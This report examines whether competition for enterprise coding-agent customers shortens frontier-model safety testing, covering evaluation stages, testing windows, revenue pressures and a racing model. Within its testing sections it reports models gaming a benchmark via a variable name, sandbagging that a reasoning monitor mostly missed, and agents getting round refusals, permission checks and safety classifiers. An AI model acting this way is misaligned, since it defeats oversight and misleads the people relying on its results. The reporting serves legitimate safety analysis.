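# How competition in enterprise coding tools affects the release timing and safety testing of frontier AI models

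## How a coding model is tested before release

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the most capable level and sell access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic in particular earn a growing share of their revenue from businesses that want help writing software. These businesses buy coding agents, products in which a model writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little supervision. A better model makes a better agent, so labs have a commercial reason to release each new model quickly. But before release, they test the model for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and weaknesses in the safeguards against both, and some of those tests take weeks. Critics suspect that competition for coding customers shortens the time spent on testing. Judging whether it does requires knowing what the testing consists of and which parts a hurried company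 could cut.

The two main coding agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both work in a loop. When a programmer asks for something, such as a fix for a failing test, the model reads the relevant files, writes a change, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. Software called the harness carries out the model's commands and returns the results. Claude Code runs in a terminal, a text window where programmers type commands. According to remarks reproduced in the newsletter thezvi (*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), its creator, Boris Cherny, uninstalled a conventional code editor in late 2025 after noticing that he had coded entirely in the terminal for several weeks. The Next Web (2026) reports that Codex can keep searchable notes during long jobs and ask the user questions while it works.

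A lab decides what to test for based on its safety framework, the published rules on which abilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. METR (2025), an organisation that tests frontier models, offers a template for such documents that covers how a company identifies and analyses risks, how it decides that a risk is acceptable, which safety and security measures it applies, what standards its evaluations must meet, and how it monitors a model after launch. The core of a framework is a set of thresholds. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help with known threats, and "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. A lab can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but it must put stronger safeguards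 in place first. Labs write these rules themselves and can change them, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done.

### From training to launch

Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and the lab must choose which to test. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company generally evaluates several checkpoints during training, then determines the model's risk level from the release candidate's abilities and the trend across earlier checkpoints. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and goes to vetted users.) Labs also make a "helpful-only" version, which answers harmful requests as readily as harmless ones, so that testers can see what the model can do when it does not refuse.

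Some checks now take place before the company's own staff can use the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use could begin. This evaluation tests whether the model stays within the limits people set for it.

Automated benchmarks are the quick part of testing. A program gives the model a task, tools and an isolated computer, then scores the result. In one test OpenAI ran on Astra, the model gets a single processor and five hours to improve a small language model. There are twelve such tasks, and twelve machines could finish them in parallel in an evening. A lab that has already built its benchmarks can run many of them overnight.

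Interpreting the scores takes longer, because someone has to look for problems that the scores alone don't reveal. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts of one biology test and found that some checkpoints had worked out the number of correct answers from a variable name containing the phrase "single_true". On a hacking benchmark, they suspected that Astra's perfect score was partly due to memory, because in one task the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different published one and used that instead. The company also revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after launch, after finding a misconfiguration in the original runs.

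A benchmark score is also only a minimum estimate of a model's abilities. OpenAI calls its results a "lower bound" because better prompts, longer runs or different tools might bring out more. Finding those improvements is called elicitation, and it takes skilled people. Refusals alone can hide much of what a model knows. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 per cent, well below the expert mark of 80, but it scored 90 when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to deal with. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the sandbagged answers.

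Some elicitation attempts take a long time. OpenAI's security experts directed Astra to break into a widely used web browser, with up to 64 copies of the model assisting it. It succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they had Astra adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. The attacks took less than two days of machine time, but people also had to prepare the target, supervise the run, check that the attack was real and notice the missing protections. More processors would not have done that work.

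Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave or give harmful help. OpenAI does some of this with automated attackers that probe a model, respond to its answers and change tactics over many turns. Other tests rely on human experts. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had specialists in biological and chemical defence try to plan catastrophes with the model's help and rate that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease, and independent experts then graded the plans. The sessions are short, but this kind of work takes weeks because testers must find and schedule the specialists and wait for the grades. Uplift trials, which measure how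 much further people get with the model than without it, take weeks for the same reasons. Anthropic reserves the right to omit such high-effort tests for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

Outside organisations repeat or extend some of this testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of help. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to an early checkpoint. In a methodology review, outsiders check the lab's tests instead of running their own; one review, for a model with downloadable weights, took several weeks. In expert probing, specialists try the model on their own tasks and score how useful it was. OpenAI has also offered early access to individual safety researchers, through a programme whose applications closed in January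 2025. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* says that this did not replace the company's formal testing.

Evaluators' contracts can make it hard to find out how long they had to test a model. OpenAI's external evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, their contract terms are confidential, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish about unreleased models. It offers to pay them, and the payment never depends on the results. A company with an unreleased product can reasonably want most of these terms. But an evaluator who felt rushed may need the lab's consent to say so in any detail, which helps explain why disputes about testing time so often involve anonymous sources.

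Testers evaluate safeguards separately. These include trained refusals, classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), monitoring and restricted access. Testers attack the model alone and then the full system, and they repeat old attacks to check that earlier repairs still work. Each new weakness they find requires a repair and another round of attacks, so nobody can know beforehand how long this stage will take.

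After testing, the lab decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group receives an internal report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Anthropic also considers external evaluators' findings when making its launch decision. A lab can also choose a staged release, giving the model to selected users first and to everyone later.

On launch day the lab publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, results and safeguards. These cards have grown long, and the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* puts Anthropic's September 2026 card at more than 200 pages. Anthropic also publishes risk reports on a separate schedule, each covering all its models. The system card is usually the best public evidence of what testing took place, but the lab writes it and can revise it. OpenAI revised the card for Astra on three dates in the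 month after launch, partly to correct numbers and partly to explain the limits of its alignment tests.

### What a short window can find

The nearest thing to a standard for testing time is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Released in July 2025, it sets out how makers of general-purpose AI can comply with the safety rules in the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signing is voluntary. Labs that sign agree to give both internal and external evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The code suggests that "at least 20 business days" is appropriate for most risks and methods, though the wording makes this an example of adequate time and not quite a fixed minimum. Signatories can skip outside evaluation if the new model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or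 if they search early and find nobody qualified.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use the 20 days as their benchmark and read it more strictly, as a requirement of the Code. In practice, external evaluators get much less time. They had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier lab that had given outsiders more than 20 business days.

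Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. They can try basic prompts and known attacks, run public benchmarks and get a rough idea of the model's abilities. They usually cannot design a new test, adapt an old one, build tools to suit the model or repeat a run that failed. The errors from such a short test are therefore mostly false negatives, in which testers miss a dangerous ability that the model has. A dangerous ability found in five days is a valid finding that more time would only refine, but the lab learns little if evaluators find nothing in that time.

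The results for Astra are at least consistent with this. The security firm Irregular tested the model on 226 hacking challenges. The model solved 86, but Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In their long supervised runs, OpenAI's own experts saw it break both a browser and the core of an operating system with such protections in place. The comparison is loose because the targets and set-ups differed. The same card contains a clearer case. The UK institute examined whether humans can follow the model's reasoning, and reported that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It also did not complete its tests of the model working as an agent, which is how coding customers use it.

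Charnock and colleagues base their 20-day figure on published practice, earlier literature and conversations with experts, not on an experiment in which matched teams got the same model for one week and for four. They also assume constant staffing, so that more days always means more hours of expert work, but ten people with two weeks might do better than three people with four. Deeper access can also make up for some lost time. For example, evaluators who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers need fewer samples to reach a firm result. Charnock and colleagues think this benefit is limited, because people need time to use deeper access. It seems safest to treat 20 business days as a reasonable standard for a major new model and a generous one for a small update. A test period of one week is then a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove negligence.

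Long testing windows also have drawbacks. Lab staff must support the evaluators, the launch may be delayed, and the model may change before the evaluators finish.

### The checkpoint and the released model

Labs often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so an evaluator who needs four weeks must either start testing an unfinished version or delay the release. Charnock and colleagues concede that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the tested version is too different from the one customers get.

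Release schedules affect the slowest tests most. Anthropic ran its automated tests for novel biological weapons on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but the people in its red-teaming sessions generally used an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, which the company calls "representative". A reader could easily miss this because the summary of findings a few pages earlier says that all the evaluations "in this section" were run on the final version.

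The tested version can differ from the released model in two ways, which can bias the results in opposite directions. First, an early checkpoint has had less training, so it may be weaker than the released model, and tests on it may understate the danger. Second, testers remove safeguards to see the worst that the model could do, and in that respect the tests overstate the danger to the public. Under the Code, labs should give evaluation teams the versions with the fewest safeguards so that they can see this worst case. However, Anthropic suspects that its helpful-only version may be more prone than the finished model to certain errors of scientific judgement, which would make it a worse guide to the model's full ability.

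Whether testing an early checkpoint suggests haste depends on how much the lab changed the model afterwards and whether it repeated the important tests on the final version. Outsiders can rarely tell unless the system card is specific about both.

The product that customers use also includes a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, and this can change on the same day as the model. OpenAI did this with Astra. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, it announced a Codex update that, together with the new model, made Codex finish tasks on one computer-use benchmark 1.9 times faster. A model that seems harmless when it answers single questions may behave differently when it has a terminal, a network connection and several hours to work unsupervised. Labs that sign the Code commit to testing with tools like those customers will have.

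### Why coding ability is a safety matter

To fix a bug, a model has to read unfamiliar code, find the fault, write something that triggers it and check the result. Attacking a system starts with much the same steps and differs mostly in purpose, so training a model to program better tends to make it better at hacking too.

Astra, which OpenAI sells partly as a coding model, was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's summary, a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The Next Web reported that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, against 78.5 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks the perfect score may be inflated,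 for the reason given above. But Astra still did far better than Sol on a new set of flaws that all became public after Astra's training data ends, and in the process it used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

Labs can't just remove a model's security skills, because honest programmers need them. Anthropic lets every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, since defenders find them this way. It uses classifiers to block other security work and admits that they also stop some harmless requests. Such blocks annoy paying customers, so a company that sells coding tools has commercial as well as technical reasons to care how strict its safeguards are.

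The other worry is that coding agents act on real systems, so an agent that misunderstands a request can delete files or send data to the wrong place. Codex therefore keeps most commands inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside it. OpenAI tested how its models respond when the reviewer refuses a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning from the working environment, such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for a way round it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. These tests used artificial situations without the usual safeguards. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than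 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, apparently to get the user's task done. That rate is low, but a busy coding agent produces a very large number of completions.

The same improvement that wins coding customers also pushes a model over a safety threshold, so the models with the most commercial value at launch tend to need the most testing.

### How testing can shrink

A lab under pressure can trim its testing in several ways without cancelling it, and some of these cuts are much easier to see from outside than others.

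- It can allow fewer days, by starting the tests later or launching earlier. This was the complaint in 2025, when OpenAI faced a report that it had cut testing to days. A lab with better automated tests may get as much done in less time, so the number of days is only a rough measure.
- It can bring in fewer testers. An evaluator that tested the last model may be absent from the next card, though evaluators can also decline, or lack the staff.
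- It can test older checkpoints and not repeat the work on the version it releases.
- It can drop tests, especially the ones that need people. Sometimes there is a good reason. OpenAI retired two of its hacking tests before Astra because models had come too close to full marks for the scores to mean anything, and it put harder ones in their place.
- It can publish the system card late, or not at all. Anyone can check this on launch day. It does not prove that the lab skipped the tests, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell.
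- It can weaken its conditions for release, so that a result which would once have delayed a launch no longer does. The testing may then be as thorough as ever and matter less.

### Four questions for each launch

A fast launch and thin testing often appear together even when neither caused the other. A computing shortage can delay a release, and training that goes well can bring it forward. Labs also compete for consumers, investors and researchers, not only for business customers. Explaining a launch or delay therefore requires answering four questions.

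1. Did the date move? A lab that releases a model sooner than people expected has not necessarily released it sooner than it planned. The best evidence is a document or a public statement that fixed the earlier plan. Often there is only an anonymous source, or the company's own word.
2. Did a rival cause the move? Two launches in the same week may be a response, a coincidence, or the result of both labs aiming at the same conference or the same quarter. It helps if somebody inside the company gave the rival as the reason at the time.
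3. Was the rivalry about coding revenue? The money at issue is what businesses pay for software tools. A lab that hurries because a competitor's chatbot is gaining consumers is also racing, but in a different market.
4. What happened to the testing? The answer should name something specific: days, testers, checkpoints, tests, the system card or the conditions for release. A date can move without any of these changing, and a lab can cut its testing without moving the date at all.

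## Why a rival's newer model makes waiting costly

Commercial pressure on release dates comes from how businesses buy AI. They pay for what they use, many can leave at any time, and they spend most of their money on recent models. Labs rent computing power years ahead and must pay for it however much they sell. So when a rival releases a better coding model, a lab that is still testing its own can expect to lose some sales every week. It is harder to say whether the lost sales would be enough to make the lab rush its launch.

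The best numbers are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so its revenue figures are more trustworthy than those in a press release. The risk of lawsuits also leads companies to list every danger they can think of. In *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) counted 94 pages of risk factors in the 335-page prospectus. A warning about "intense competition" in those pages is therefore weak evidence that anyone at Anthropic is hurrying, and the sales figures are more useful.

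### How businesses pay

Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). In all of 2023 it was $41 million. Coding tools account for a good part of the rise, but it is hard to say how much. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts Claude Code's run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) at over $2.5 billion in February 2026, a little under a fifth of the company's $14 billion. Coding's true share must be higher, because other companies build coding tools on Claude and pay Anthropic for each request.

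Anthropic earned 79 per cent of its revenue from usage fees in the first nine months of 2026 and the rest from subscriptions, according to *Anthropic* (2026), a profile by the research firm Sacra. Usage is charged by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 for every million tokens it reads and $20 for every million it writes. Fable 5.1 costs $10 and $50 for the same amounts.

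A coding agent uses many tokens because it rereads files and error messages each time it repeats its loop. A job that reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $10 on Opus or $25 on Fable at list prices. A company can run thousands of these jobs without adding users, so its bill can grow quickly. The bill can still grow this way on a subscription. Anthropic's self-service plan for large companies charges for usage on top of a fee that starts at $20 per person per month.

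Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent. As The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains, this means that a group of customers who spent $100 a year ago now spends roughly $900. To calculate the figure, the company takes every customer that spent at least a dollar in a given three months and divides their spending a year later by their spending then. Customers that left count as zero, and the calculation leaves out new customers and individuals on the Pro and Max plans. A few very large accounts can pull up an average like this, so OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) recommends looking at medians. But more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 the year before, so the growth was not confined to a handful of buyers.

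### How easily they leave

Muppidi and Hirsch report that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could reduce or cancel their spending at any time, so a bill that grew ninefold in a year can also shrink. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises buyers to resist long-term contracts.

There is less evidence of how customers use this freedom. Sacra writes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as each release changes which model is best. Such switching would put pressure on release dates, but Sacra gives no data for it. It does mention that the legal-software company Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI in 2026, which shows that a sizeable customer can switch. However, Spellbook switched after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, so a better model from OpenAI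 may have played no part in the decision.

Vercel is a platform that passes developers' requests on to different companies' models. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, processed 13 per cent of the text on the platform in April 2026 and more than half by August, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (2026). So developers can move much of their usage within four months. Spending moved much less, and Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of it. Presumably the developers sent bulk work to the cheap open models and kept paying Anthropic for the difficult tasks.

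In PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), by contrast, analysts expect that a better model elsewhere won't dislodge Claude Code, because companies have built it into their compliance procedures and the systems that automatically check and ship their software. They think a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to twelve months, while switching costs last. They also credit Claude Code with 54 per cent of enterprise coding. Such figures come from surveys, some of them by investors in the labs, and the results can vary widely depending on whether a survey counts companies, users or dollars. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports a more modest finding from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026, though this doesn't show which company sold more.

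In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to switch off its top models for everyone to comply with a government order. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) cites Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, who said that teams that had planned for losing a supplier barely noticed the shutdown, while everyone else had to scramble. In a survey of 500 American executives by the automation company Zapier, 47 per cent said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier became unavailable the next day.

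Both views are probably right about different customers. A developer who uses Claude through another company's tool can often pick a different model from a menu. A bank that has spent months fitting Claude Code into its approval process will not switch because a rival's model scores a few points higher for a few months. A lab therefore has reason to hurry to keep the first kind of customer but has some time with the second, and the public figures don't separate the revenue from each.

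### How quickly a model ages

Model versions released from April to September 2026 brought in over 80 per cent of revenue from July to September, according to the prospectus passage that OnlyCFO reproduces.

When a new Opus comes out, customers of the old one switch to it, and their spending then counts as revenue from a new model. If the new version had arrived a month late, most of them would presumably have kept paying for the old one, at least until a rival offered something clearly better. The 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue that came from new models therefore measures how quickly customers upgrade, and only part of it depended on the releases.

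That part may still be large. Anthropic told investors that each new version of Claude has boosted sales, and Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, takes the 80 per cent as a sign that new models are key to growth. OnlyCFO is more interested in what it means for costs. A software company can usually sell a finished product for years, but Anthropic has to keep paying for new models to sustain the revenue it already has. If half of research spending counted as a cost of sales, OnlyCFO calculates, the gross margin for the first half of 2026 would have been about 55.5 per cent. (The choice of half is arbitrary, as OnlyCFO admits.)

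A short shelf life also makes delaying a launch more expensive. If a model sells well for about six months before something newer replaces it, an extra month of testing takes away up to a sixth of that period, unless the replacement is also delayed by a month. A lab can arrange that when the replacement is its own next model, but it has no control over when a rival releases one.

### A quarter of slower growth

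Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026. In the third quarter it grew by 47 per cent, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion, according to the amended prospectus reported in CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* on 2 November. (Earlier accounts gave 45 per cent, based on a slightly lower revenue estimate.) That is still fast growth, but the cause of the slowdown matters because growth would also be expected to slow if rivals' models were taking sales.

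Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, suggests several causes: people disliked Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and some customers objected to Anthropic's data retention terms for Fable users. There are also claims that businesses use less AI in the summer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is approaching saturation. Customers had also started to complain about the cost, and Axios was already reporting corporate pushback on AI bills in June.

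Lower prices explain only a little of the slowdown in growth. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million from the second quarter to the third, according to Sacra. Adding that back gives growth of roughly 52 per cent, still far below 144 per cent. The cuts probably reduced revenue by less than Anthropic estimated, since cheaper tokens encourage people to use more.

Only some of these explanations involve a rival, and nobody has separated their effects. The complaint about the Opus models counts against the idea that a lab can protect its revenue by launching often. Anthropic released one Opus model after another, and growth still slowed. If Zvi is right, this was because customers didn't like them much. A lab under pressure needs a model that is better in daily use, and launching early does not provide one.

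Investors reacted to the slowdown, though it is hard to say how strongly. Some had valued Anthropic at roughly $2 trillion, but Reuters reported that they valued it at about $1.5 trillion after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event. A fall of that size would far exceed any revenue Anthropic could lose in a month. But investors were also selling AI shares generally that autumn, as *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes. Zvi also noted that the company's valuation on prediction markets fell by only about 4 per cent in response to the third-quarter number, much of which people had already guessed.

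OpenAI competed on price as well as quality. In July it cut the price of one of its flagship models to a fifth of what it had been, according to Hürriyet Daily News, and in September Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20 per cent. On OpenRouter, another service that passes requests to many models, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens in the week to 18 August and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, though OpenRouter warns that tokens are a poor guide to spending. Price cuts matter for release dates because a lab that is losing customers can make its existing model cheaper instead of launching an unfinished one early. The lab gives up some revenue, but it can cut the price the same day without any new safety testing.

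### Bills that stay the same

Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts Anthropic's long-term purchases and leases for computing at $900.9 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030. Anthropic can get out of some of these commitments, such as a SpaceX deal that Muppidi and Hirsch say it can leave from 2027 with 90 days' notice. Under contracts without such a clause, Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the computers. OnlyCFO points out that customers can reduce their spending much faster than Anthropic can reduce its obligations.

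Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of the slightly smaller total in the November amendment falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, an average of $5.8 billion a month. Anthropic's revenue averaged $5.65 billion a month in the third quarter. If sales had stopped growing at the end of September, the computing bills alone would have used up all of the revenue. Sales did keep growing, and Sacra estimates that they reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October, or about $6.7 billion a month. Still, Anthropic has signed contracts that only make sense if it keeps growing.

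Fixed bills also make a lost sale more expensive. If Anthropic paid for computers only when customers used them, it would save some money every time a customer went elsewhere. With chips it has already rented, it saves very little, so nearly the whole sale comes off its profit. It can make up for some of this by using the idle chips to train its next model.

A company that outgrows its computing contracts also pays more. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing power on short-term deals at higher prices. It had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one.

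### What a month of waiting costs

No public document gives the amount Anthropic would lose if it held back a model for a month, but the third-quarter figures allow a rough illustration. The European Code of Practice suggests 20 business days for testing, which is about a month.

1. Revenue in the quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $5.65 billion a month.
2. Growth of 47 per cent over three months is about 13.6 per cent a month, since 1.136 multiplied by itself three times is about 1.47.
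3. One month without growth therefore costs 13.6 per cent of $5.65 billion, which is about $0.77 billion. (With the earlier growth figure of 45 per cent, the answer is closer to $0.7 billion.)

This calculation assumes that all growth comes from new models, so that a month's wait stops it completely. That is surely too strong, because existing customers keep finding new work for the models they have. The calculation also treats the quarter's growth as steady up to the end of September. Sacra's estimates of the annual rate, $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October, suggest growth nearer 7 per cent a month, which would cut the cost to about $0.4 billion. For that one month, $0.77 billion looks like a high estimate.

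The other two assumptions make the estimate too low. The first is that no existing customer leaves during the wait. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in 21 per cent of third-quarter revenue, an average of about $240 million a month each, so losing even one would add noticeably to the total. The second is that sales catch up as soon as the model comes out. If growth instead resumes from the lower level, Anthropic earns about 12 per cent less each month than it would have without the wait, and the loss keeps growing until sales catch up.

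Even so, Anthropic could afford the $0.77 billion cost of a month's delay, which is about half a per cent of the $146.6 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But that cost would have more than doubled the operating loss in the last quarterly results investors saw before the company went public. Fear of running out of money therefore gives an executive little reason to rush a launch to avoid a month's testing, but concern about the next set of accounts gives them more.

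### The longer race

A lab that delays may also lose its place in a longer race, and that loss would not show up in a month's sales. Economists have studied such races for decades, mostly for patents. Gan (2026) applies the idea to frontier labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a race between AI labs that starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and the rest serves customers. A lab that devotes more to capability finishes sooner, but safety research has less time to reduce the danger. If any lab causes a catastrophe, all of them lose everything.

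If no catastrophe happens, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and their chances depend on when they finish. Write T₁, T₂ and so on for the labs' finishing dates in months. With N labs in the race, the chance that lab n wins is

pₙ = e^(−κTₙ) / (e^(−κT₁) + … + e^(−κT_N))

The constant κ (kappa) sets how much it helps to be early. At zero the prize is a lottery, and at very high values the first to finish almost always wins. Gan uses 0.075, which means that a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Each lab then picks the research share that makes the following product as large as possible:

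(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for waiting) × (Π × pₙ + B)

Here Π is the value of the prize, and B is what a surviving lab is worth whether it wins or not.

Slowing down is worthwhile when an extra month reduces the accumulated risk by enough. Gan's first proposition states how much is enough. If one rule bound all the labs, an extra month would only need to reduce the risk by r, the monthly discount rate, because the prize would still go to one of them however slowly they went. A lab that decides for itself demands much more. It counts only its own fraction of the danger that its speed creates, and by slowing down it gives its rivals a better chance at the prize. Its hurdle is

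Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25 per cent and π at one half. The hurdle is then about 8.3 per cent, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, the contest for the prize.

| How the labs choose | Risk reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Share of computing spent on capability | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
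|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Each for itself, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each for itself, speed affects the prize | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

The second proposition is that more labs make each one race harder. The hurdle is 5.0 per cent with two labs, 8.3 per cent with three and 10.6 per cent with four. This holds if the total danger at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as others join, though the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

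The third proposition concerns openness. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan doesn't expect this in practice because labs publish late, keep some work private and have foreign competitors.

One lab may also see little point in slowing down alone. In the model, when a single lab cuts its research to the common-rule level, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is about a quarter of the reduction achieved when all three follow the rule. On Zvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic likewise will not slow the frontier unless the rest of the industry does too.

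The exact numbers deserve little weight. Gan chose κ so that the racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, so the model cannot be evidence that the contest is this strong. The 75 per cent is a judgement from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At 25 per cent, the contest explains less than half of the extra risk on average. Below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes the labs race at the assumed speed, and Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent. The model's number ought to be higher than those estimates, because the surveys cover AI in general and Gan's figure assumes an all-out race. The finding that a prize for being early makes labs go faster than they would jointly choose seems more robust than the size of the effect.

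A bigger problem with applying Gan's model to coding tools is that it leaves out customer revenue. Its labs serve customers but earn nothing that counts towards their payoff, so a rival's gains in the coding market cannot speed them up. The finishing date in Gan's model is also not a release date. A lab can finish an AI model, let its own researchers use it and spend a month testing it before customers get access, while the race to the next one continues. Delaying training, however, does push back the finishing date. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

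Suppose, though, that a month of extra testing did put a lab a month behind two level rivals, perhaps because the revenue would have paid for more chips or because researchers could not use the model until the tests were over. With Gan's κ, its chance of the prize would fall from 33.3 to 31.7 per cent. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, an illustrative figure, the lost chance would be worth about $16 billion, some twenty times the month of growth calculated above. Leaders who think this way will feel far more pressure than one would expect from the lab's accounts, even if they do not care about coding revenue for its own sake.

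Gan's model also can't show whether labs would cut their testing, because it fixes safety effort in advance. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is closer to that question. In Gan's summary, it showed how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Gan does test a requirement that every lab spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety. The risk falls from 75 to about 54 per cent, and the labs give up some of the extra safety to race faster.

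### What customers pay for besides speed

Testing can also help a lab sell its product. If a coding agent damages a customer's systems, that customer may not come back, so some of what labs call safety testing is ordinary quality control. If customers value reliability enough, a lab that skips the tests to launch early could lose more sales than it gains.

There is little evidence that customers behave this way. PitchBook's point about compliance procedures offers some support, since a company whose lawyers and security staff had to approve a tool presumably asked how it behaves. Charles Radclyffe, who runs the software company EA Global AI, told ITPro that buying AI "needs to become a resilience conversation", which suggests that for many buyers it isn't one yet. Radclyffe is mostly concerned that the service might be interrupted. Neither source gives an example of a customer choosing a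 lab because it tested its model for longer.

Customers also have more reason to pay for some tests than others. A bank wants to know whether an agent will obey its access rules, but it has hardly any commercial reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, because the bank would bear almost none of the harm. Gan's labs ignore most of the danger they create for the same reason. Competition for business customers could therefore lead a lab to improve its reliability tests and cut back its slow, expensive work with biologists and outside evaluators, without necessarily reducing the total amount of testing.

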